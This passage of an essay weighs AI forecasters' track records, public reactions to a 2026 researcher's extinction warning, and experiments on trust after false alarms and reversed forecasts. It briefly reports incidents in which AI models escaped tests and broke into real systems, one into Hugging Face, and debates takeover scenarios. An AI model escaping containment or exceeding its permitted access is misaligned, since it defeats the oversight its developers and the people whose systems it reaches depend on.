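The same general improvement in AI models raised all three test scores, so they are not independent evidence. Together they favour the experts over the superforecasters by much less than the roughly 17 to one that independent scores would give. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate technological progress in general. Both groups forecast much more accurately than educated members of the public.

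The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked members to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would record by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so most of the rise the panel expected by the end of the year had happened less than three weeks after the survey opened.

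In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median year of 2050 if that happened. The panel's definition is demanding, because the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, 2050 is two decades later than the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. The next two years of measurements should show which group is further off.

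People who already worried about AI have not consistently overestimated its progress. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

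| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

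The forecasters were almost exactly right on a fifth benchmark, in machine-learning research. This anxious group overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and it underestimated revenue by nearly half. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters most clearly overestimated how worried other people would be.

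Sceptics have also been too quick to declare a turning point. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* reported "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median timelines did lengthen that year, but they shortened again in spring 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic after about three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wanted the American labs to agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

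The sentence about the end of the decade describes what other people believe and gives no probability, and "could" is true of any risk above zero. The same night, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. According to NDTV, he added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence created by AI that improves itself.

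Both claims soon lost their details. Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", which shortened the deadline by several years. Coxon strengthened his own claim. On 5 October he told members of New York's city council that he thought humanity would probably lose control of AI and that this could end in extinction, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). He was now giving his own forecast rather than reporting his colleagues' views, though he still gave no date.

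If people are alive and well in 2036, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's 10% forecast, though many will say he was wrong.

Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares them with similar resignation posts by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, which drew about a million. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen because most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

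His colleagues' support is better evidence, at least about what people in the industry believe. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that Coxon had left two months before he would have received any of his shares.

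### The replies to Coxon

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, defended Coxon against invented stories about his career and politics. He accepted Coxon's account of what his colleagues think, but did not accept that they were right. He argued that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every last person, and he had never seen a convincing explanation of how it would do that. He thought the best attempt, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was weak on this point.

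Yudkowsky usually answers that anyone can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. That prediction works in chess because both players start with the same pieces. Marcus doubts that an AI would have enough resources to win, and forecasting how intelligent it will be can't resolve that doubt.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air" and that no interviewer had asked where it came from. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball countered by citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI's staff for turning off safeguards and leaving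 the model a route to the internet.

Ball is right about the number, because Hubinger did not show how he reached it. His point about the break-in is less damaging than he thinks, because people who warn about AI expect companies in a race to be careless. Ball also argued that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong. That may be true of promises to cure all disease, which he mentions, but recent forecasts of AI's abilities have a better record. In a longer October essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball put less weight on probabilities and argued that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

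Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, had attacked the reasoning itself two years before Coxon resigned. In a paper summarized by the Internet Governance Project (2024), which he directs, he argued that a machine cannot have a general intelligence, that people wrongly credit machines with desires of their own, and that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. The first objection hardly affects forecasts like Lifland's, which define each milestone by the work an AI can do. The second is open to doubt after the Hugging Face break-in, where the model did something its makers had not wanted, whether or not it "desired" anything. The third, which is close to Marcus's, is the hardest to answer.

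### Have they been crying wolf?

Some people make this charge against prophets of doom in general. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists AI as the latest in a series of feared catastrophes that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Andrew Doyle takes Coxon seriously but expects many people to lump Coxon together with Guy McPherson, an ecologist who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026. Other people made these failed predictions, about other dangers, and no such list could include a correct prediction of extinction because no one would be left to write it.

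To accuse AI forecasters in particular of false alarms, critics need claims with dates, and some exist. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, which was wrong by years. But many of the supposed false alarms never had a date. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Companies went on to build far more powerful models without a catastrophe. Critics can fairly call the letter premature, but it proposed caution and did not predict a catastrophe.

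Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes the broadest version of the charge, writing that none of the warnings about mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control has come to pass. The claim about loss of control was already out of date. Huamani (2026) had reported a month earlier, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. These incidents were the sort of early step that the warnings describe, though nothing like the end of the world.

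OpenAI's much-mocked 2019 warning about GPT-2 was too early and about the wrong model, but it was roughly right about the harms. Ball says the public should worry about fraud and about deepfakes that subvert democracy. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, lists cybercrime and misinformation. These are close to the dangers for which OpenAI held back the model.

Forecasters also underestimated one danger in 2025. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Many had doubted that AI could give real help to someone without expert training. However, the higher rating reflects what a model could help someone do and doesn't mean that an attack occurred.

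People who warn about AI deserve a good deal of trust on what it will be able to do, because their forecasts have mostly been more accurate than the doubters' since 2022, though their exact dates deserve less trust. They have also been right about some of the smaller harms. Their record gives little reason either to believe or to dismiss a forecast of extinction, which depends on steps that nobody has yet been able to test.

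Marcus fears that people will have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives. The polls from 2026 don't show whether that is happening. Lichtenberg cites several in which large majorities opposed building data centres quickly or nearby, but people can oppose data centres for other reasons, such as their electricity bills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, but this measures optimism, not trust in warnings. American officials disagreed about the warning within days of Coxon's posts. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

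## Experiments on trust after a false alarm or a reversed forecast

Polls can show that people distrust a source, but seldom whether an earlier mistake is the reason. In an experiment, researchers control how often a forecast fails and can compare people who saw many failures with people who saw few. Roulston and Smith had no such evidence in 2004 when they argued for raising the threshold for warnings, so they assumed how steeply compliance falls as false alarms become more common. Researchers have since tested this relationship, mostly with forecasts of ice, tornadoes and floods.

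### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students in Washington State to run a road maintenance company for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and a frost on unsalted roads cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. They saw the forecast temperature, some also saw the chance of frost, and all but a control group got a computer's advice on whether to salt. The analysis covered 354 students.

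The computer recommended salting at a different chance of frost in each group. The table uses figures from LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which describes the same experiment.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
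| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how well a student's choices matched the advice with how well the control group's choices would have matched it by coincidence. A score of 1 means the advice had no influence.

When false alarms rose from 29 in 45 recommendations to 38 in 56, compliance fell from 1.16 to 1.05. This could be a cry-wolf effect, although the share of false alarms rose only from 64% to 68%, which few people would notice. Students may instead have ignored the advice because it had become less useful, as the computer now recommended salting on almost every night. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

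The students who received the fewest false alarms trusted the forecasts most, but the advice did not influence their decisions. They were right to ignore it, because the computer had missed 11 of the 18 frosts. A survey that measured only trust would not show that they had ignored the advice.

LeClerc also tested Roulston and Smith's proposal directly. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% left compliance almost unchanged (1.10 instead of 1.11) and did not significantly improve trust or decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the chance of frost raised compliance to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920. Trust also rose, but that difference could be due to chance.

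Showing people a probability can make them less likely to take worthwhile precautions when the probability is low, which matters for warnings about unlikely disasters. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 17%. Students who saw the probabilities did better overall than those who saw only a temperature, but they salted less often when the chance was between 17% and 23%, probably because a chance of 20% sounded too low to worry about. When LeClerc gave a new group both the probability and the advice, they took no more unwise risks than the control group.

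### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. If false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found this pattern in American tornado records up to 2004. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

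Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of 17 severe storms, and asked what they had done. They estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher in a person's county lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter by about 39%.

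These figures are less solid than 804 interviews would suggest. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the researchers were in effect comparing 17 counties, which may have differed in other ways. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with about 13% of the counties' residents.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched each answer to five years of local warnings. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely, not less, to say they had acted.

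But this survey could easily have missed a real effect. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in a respondent's county were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning was false. The false alarm ratio was also a poor measure of what people had experienced, because the typical county had only about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, and one more confirmed tornado would have lowered its ratio by eight percentage points.

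On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, and their guesses were unrelated to the true figures. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some described a siren test.

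In a large regional survey for *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system made many mistakes trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Beliefs about the system's mistakes partly reflected how accurate local warnings had been. However, distrust could also affect these beliefs, because someone who already distrusts the agency may remember its mistakes better.

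The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor and colleagues asked about an event a few weeks old, Lim and colleagues asked people to remember further back, and Ripberger and colleagues asked about an imaginary storm. It is also hard to see how people would change their behaviour in response to a false-alarm ratio they can't estimate. They may react to a few vivid cases, or places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason. A modest cry-wolf effect seems likely to me, but only because three of the four studies point that way, and none of them gives a reliable estimate of its size.

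The answer matters because forecasters have already acted on their fear that false alarms will make people ignore warnings. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 the Weather Service has issued fewer false alarms but has detected a smaller share of tornadoes.

### Probabilities against plain advice

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared two ways of giving a warning. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of them and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round but averaged 50%, so without a forecast it made sense to take the risk at 75 tokens and pay at 25, and most students did. Some then received a recommendation each round, some the exact probability of a loss, and some both.

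The table shows how often students made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| What students saw | Paying 75 when the risk was high | Skipping a payment of 75 when the risk was lower | Skipping a payment of 25 when the risk was low | Paying 25 when the risk was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% | 28% | 70% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% | 68% | 87% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% | 94% | 78% |
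| Both | 82% | 83% | 91% | 83% |

Paying 75 tokens was the better choice only when the chance of a loss was above 75%, and paying 25 was better when the chance was above 25%. The second column of figures covers the rounds in which the chance was below 75%.

Plain recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when students would have taken the recommended action anyway, but probabilities worked much better when students had to break a habit, as most warnings require people to do. Giving students both a recommendation and a probability kept most of each advantage.

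Wrong forecasts help explain the difference. Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including those that missed a loss. They estimated that each additional error lowered the odds that a student would break the habit when the forecast called for it, by about 5% for students who could see a probability and about 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. Errors did not make students less likely to follow forecasts that agreed with their habit. People who lose faith in a forecaster seem to go back to what they would have done without one, so they will probably do nothing in response to a discredited warning about a new danger.

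### When something "unlikely" happens

An institution can also lose credibility by playing down a danger that then occurs. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about an erupting volcano. An expert called it "unlikely" that lava would travel 3.5 km, gave a "20% likelihood", or used both the word and the number. The lava then went further.

The expert lost credibility in every version, but lost the least when the forecast gave only a number and the most when it gave only a word. Putting the word first, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", damaged credibility significantly more than giving the number alone. The climate panel's reports rely on words like "unlikely". Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of floods and forest fires. In these, a range such as 10–30% protected the expert's credibility about as well as a single figure.

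People can think less of an expert and still take the same precautions. The wording had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to evacuate the city the next time, and no consistent effect on how much they would pay for insurance.

Jenkins and colleagues suspected that "unlikely" hurts an expert's credibility because it directs attention to the event not happening, whereas "a 20% chance" directs attention to both outcomes. Their earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, fits this idea, since numbers protected the expert when an "unlikely" event happened but not when a "likely" event failed to happen. The second case is a false alarm, so numbers may do little to protect a forecaster who has confidently predicted a disaster.

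In 2019 other researchers tested the explanation on 258 people and then on 601, using a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. They also included forecasts that turned out well. When the price rose after the adviser had called a rise improbable, an adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". When the price fell, as the forecast implied, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more. For "likely" events, it made no difference whether the adviser used a word or a number.

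Vague words can therefore benefit a forecaster. In the first experiment, the number had an advantage of 0.96 standard deviations after a surprise, and the word had an advantage of 0.80 after the expected result. If forecasts of 20% are well calibrated, the expected result happens 80% of the time, so the word's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.45 standard deviations. The same calculation for the second experiment, with a 25% event, gives about 0.15. These figures are rough because each person judged only one forecast, but they suggest why experts might prefer words even though readers understand numbers better. When asked to turn "unlikely" into a percentage, people in the second experiment answered 48% on average.

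### Forecasts that change before the outcome

Forecasters often revise a forecast before anyone knows whether it was right. *AI 2027*, for example, has revised its forecast several times. Many forecasters worry that revisions make them look unreliable. In 2020 Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested this by asking people to decide whether to close schools using two snow forecasts for the same day, one issued two days ahead and the other one day ahead. Inaccurate forecasts damaged trust more than inconsistent ones did, so a forecaster who keeps an outdated figure for the sake of consistency risks losing more trust than one who revises it.

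Burgeno and Joslyn studied the question again in 2023 and found that revised forecasts raised trust. They suggested that a change alerts people to uncertainty and makes them more cautious. Adding the probability of heavy snow also reduced the damage from inaccurate forecasts and led to better decisions.

People seem able to follow probabilities even when forecasts are revised often. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) showed 489 students 40 simulated storms, with seven forecasts for each. Students who saw percentages understood the danger best, made the best decisions about sheltering and trusted the forecasts most. Students trusted colour-coded forecasts least, and often took the colours to show how severe a tornado would be instead of how likely it was.

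In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID-19 projections, which divided people by party as weather forecasts rarely do. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise support for science-based policy at first, but a later reversal could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. Emphasizing uncertainty also lowered trust in some versions, so a forecaster who is honest about it may lose some trust at the start. Criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected it less.

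Eleonore Batteux and colleagues found a clearer benefit from admitting uncertainty. In an experiment published in 2022, 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, which either expressed certainty or stated the uncertainties. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident version. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the confident version would have lost more trust than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60% of the time.

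In a German study, by contrast, people trusted scientists less after the scientists' statements proved wrong but did not change their own health intentions. The two results may be compatible. Batteux and colleagues asked about the same vaccine that the announcement had described, so the new information gave people a much stronger reason to reconsider than a general loss of trust in scientists would.

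### Apologies and explanations

Most experiments on apologies involve workplaces or money games, not forecasts. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview in which an accountant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate cheating. Denials backfired, however, when later evidence showed guilt. The false date for the Himalayan glaciers was a failure of competence, so an early apology was probably the climate panel's best response. The World Health Organization was accused of corruption in 2010, and a prompt denial with evidence would have served it better than five months of near silence.

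In a 2006 paper, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied a game in which one player could keep money that another had entrusted to them. Trust recovered after a series of fair moves, and it recovered faster if the player promised to change. But if the player had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and consistently fair play. This is a good reason for institutions not to misdescribe an old forecast when defending it.

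Forecasters may find it hard to regain trust through better results alone. In one of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, students who first received a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. They had no way of knowing why the early forecasts had been poor or whether anyone had fixed the problem.

Explaining why errors happen can help preserve trust. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from a computer. After seeing the computer make mistakes, people distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence that a forecaster has improved. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also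 recommends openness to reduce scepticism.

Explaining how a forecaster reaches a recommendation seems to help much less than showing the probability itself. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how they had calculated their advice from the cost, the loss and the probability. Those students were not significantly more likely to follow a warning than students who received the advice without an explanation, and showing the probability helped more. LeClerc got a similar result after explaining the arithmetic behind the advice on salting roads.

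### How far these results apply to long-range warnings

Most of the people in these experiments made a choice, saw the result within seconds and chose again. The students in Bolton and Katok's experiment had 100 rounds to learn how far they could rely on a forecast. A warning about AI or the climate that covers several decades may have only one outcome, and many of the people who heard the warning may not live to see it.

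The dangers in the games were also common. Frost came on 18 of LeClerc's 60 nights, so students soon learned that it was a real threat. But if a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 60% chance of going 50 years without one. People who judge risks from experience tend to underestimate the chance of rare events, and a long quiet period could persuade them that a correct 1% forecast was wrong.

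Students in the games lost points or a few dollars for mistakes, and protection always worked and had a known price. Nobody can say how much a slowdown in AI development would cost or whether it would prevent the harm. The students also had the forecast in front of them when they learned the outcome, whereas most people who judged *The Limits to Growth* had only a critic's account of what it said. No wording can fully protect a forecast from being judged that way.

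The single forecasts that Jenkins and colleagues tested look more like long-range warnings, but their participants did not live near the volcano and rated the expert a second time only minutes after the first. The story moved forward two years from one screen to the next. None of these researchers followed people over the years when a forecast remains unresolved, forecasters revise its date and other people argue about what it originally said.

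## How AI risk warnings could be worded and hedged

Most experiments on wording last less than an hour, but two large institutions have revised the hedges in their forecasts (the words, numbers and conditions that limit how strong a claim is) after famous mistakes. US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Bank of England failed to foresee how high inflation would rise in 2022.

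### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war, US intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They wrote that Iraq had banned chemical and biological weapons and, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They hedged many of their findings, introducing several with "we judge" or "we assess" and admitting that they lacked specific information on many parts of the programmes. The State Department's intelligence office disagreed about the nuclear programme. In a box at the end, the agencies rated their confidence in the main findings, and they had high confidence that Iraq possessed the banned weapons.

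No such weapons turned up after the invasion. The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush had appointed, told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the commission accepted that Iraq's history had made suspicion reasonable, but it found that analysts had let the suspicion harden into a presumption and had not told policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

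The public saw fewer of the hedges than officials did. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller, Carnegie Endowment, 2004) compares the classified estimate with the version that the CIA released a week before the vote. The public version dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from five findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact. It also left out the confidence ratings and the agencies' dissents. The CIA made these cuts before any journalist saw the text, although forecasters often blame journalists for dropping hedges.

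### Directive 203

In 2004 Congress ordered the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The agencies' rules for analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, followed in 2007. A revision by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gave the probability words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
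| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On the climate panel's scale, by contrast, "likely" covers everything above 66%, including what the panel calls "very likely". American analysts must also put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, because confidence describes the strength of the evidence rather than the chance of the event. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the first has good evidence. Analysts should also explain changes from earlier judgements and, where appropriate, list signs that would change their minds.

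The fixed meanings help mainly when readers can see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from real intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. A link to the table or a pop-up helped much less. The directive doesn't require analysts to print the numbers, so the agencies have missed an easy improvement.

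Confidence levels have worked less well. In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University reported that agencies still disagreed about what the levels measured, that the levels had confused senior readers, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2002 estimate had already used confidence levels without defining them.

Nobody knows whether the directive made American estimates more accurate. Friedman (2014), a political scientist, found that the agencies graded how analysts worked but had never systematically checked how often they were right. Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed that such checks are possible in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which scored more than 1,500 Canadian forecasts and found them well calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from NATO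 countries and their partners. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. These quick survey answers measure officials' intuition, not the directive's effect. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, and AI forecasters could easily adopt similar training.

### The Bank of England's scenarios

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in 2022, according to the Economics Observatory, against a target of 2%. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that other central banks and British forecasters had forecast about as badly, because the war in Ukraine and disrupted supply chains had surprised nearly everyone.

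Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank of England presented its forecasts. Its central forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, even when the committee that sets the rates disagreed. A reader could mistake this conditional calculation for the committee's opinion. Bernanke advised the Bank to give the forecast less prominence, publish alternative scenarios beside it, and report its past errors and what it had done about them. He also wanted to drop the fan charts, which show uncertainty as widening bands, because they had weak foundations and the public paid them little attention. The Bank accepted all 12 of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

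In January 2026 the Bank published its first report evaluating its forecasts. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the rate-setting committee, describes how staff reran the models behind the August 2021 forecast using actual energy prices and other outside conditions. The differences between these conditions and the original assumptions explained much of the largest error. The International Energy Agency could use the same method to show how much of its error on solar power came from changes in policy. AI forecasters could use it to separate errors caused by a wrong assumption about computing power from those caused by a wrong model of progress.

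In April 2026, with energy prices uncertain because of the war with Iran, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in the mildest scenario. Bernanke had advised publishing scenarios alongside a central forecast, so the Bank went further than he recommended. Taylor objected that scenarios don't show which outcome is most likely, and he defended the fan charts for at least showing a range. It is too early to know whether the changes have made people trust the Bank more.

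### Options for AI forecasters

Giving a probability with a range is the simplest improvement on "could". Readers can weigh the probability against the cost of a precaution, and in experiments this format protected experts' credibility when an "unlikely" event happened. But a range of 1–19% might describe disagreement among ten people or one person's uncertainty. Forecasters should also give a central figure, because someone who thinks 1% and 19% equally plausible should act as if the chance were 10%. Without that figure, readers will choose whichever end of the range they prefer.

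Forecasters can give a median date and a range instead of a single year. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He could have said there was an even chance of it by 2030 and at least a one in ten chance that it would arrive after 2050. That is short enough for a newspaper, and no outcome by 2031 could prove it wrong. The weakness of giving a range is that an official can accept all of it and still plan only for the most convenient date.

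A conditional warning doesn't need a date. For example, a forecaster might say that if a company lets AI build its successors without independent testing, there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of them. The company can then see what to change. The overall risk also depends on how likely the condition is to hold. If that likelihood is 40%, this route adds four percentage points (0.4 × 0.1). But if companies do the tests, nobody will learn whether the 10% was right. Readers may also forget the "if", as they did with *The Limits to Growth*.

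Some companies have turned such conditions into capability thresholds, which set out in advance what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. People can agree on a threshold while disagreeing about when a model will reach it. A threshold also commits a company before it has a valuable product to protect. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Companies can also weaken their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

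Intermediate predictions let people check a forecast before its final date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. It gave few earlier signs to check, so a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, worked backwards from the forecast to supply some. He estimated that, if the forecast was right, AI would speed up Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times by March 2026 and about five times by September, then do virtually all their work by December. He would count the forecast as clearly false if, by July 2027, AI obviously could not do things like run AI research without people. In late 2025, before forecasters reversed that year's predictions of slower progress, he gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He also had to guess how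 sure Anthropic was, because its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could". The drawback of an outsider's milestones is that the forecaster can disown them.

Publishing a schedule for grading forecasts makes misses harder to forget. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with predictions for the next 12 months, and its writers grade them a year later without changing the wording. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. People who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially with partly correct ones, which made up five of the ten from 2025. The predictions also have no probabilities, so the 48% success rate can't show whether they were well calibrated. That rate would be excellent for ten-to-one long shots but poor for near certainties.

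Forecasters can also separate the forecast from any policy demand, so that somebody who opposes a ban on advanced AI could accept a forecast of danger without seeming to accept the ban. Under Directive 203, analysts must not let a preferred policy influence their judgements. But a probability alone doesn't tell people what to do, and students in Bolton and Katok's experiment did well with both a probability and a recommendation. An institution could publish the forecast first, then a separate recommendation with the costs and values behind it.

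### Rewriting one warning

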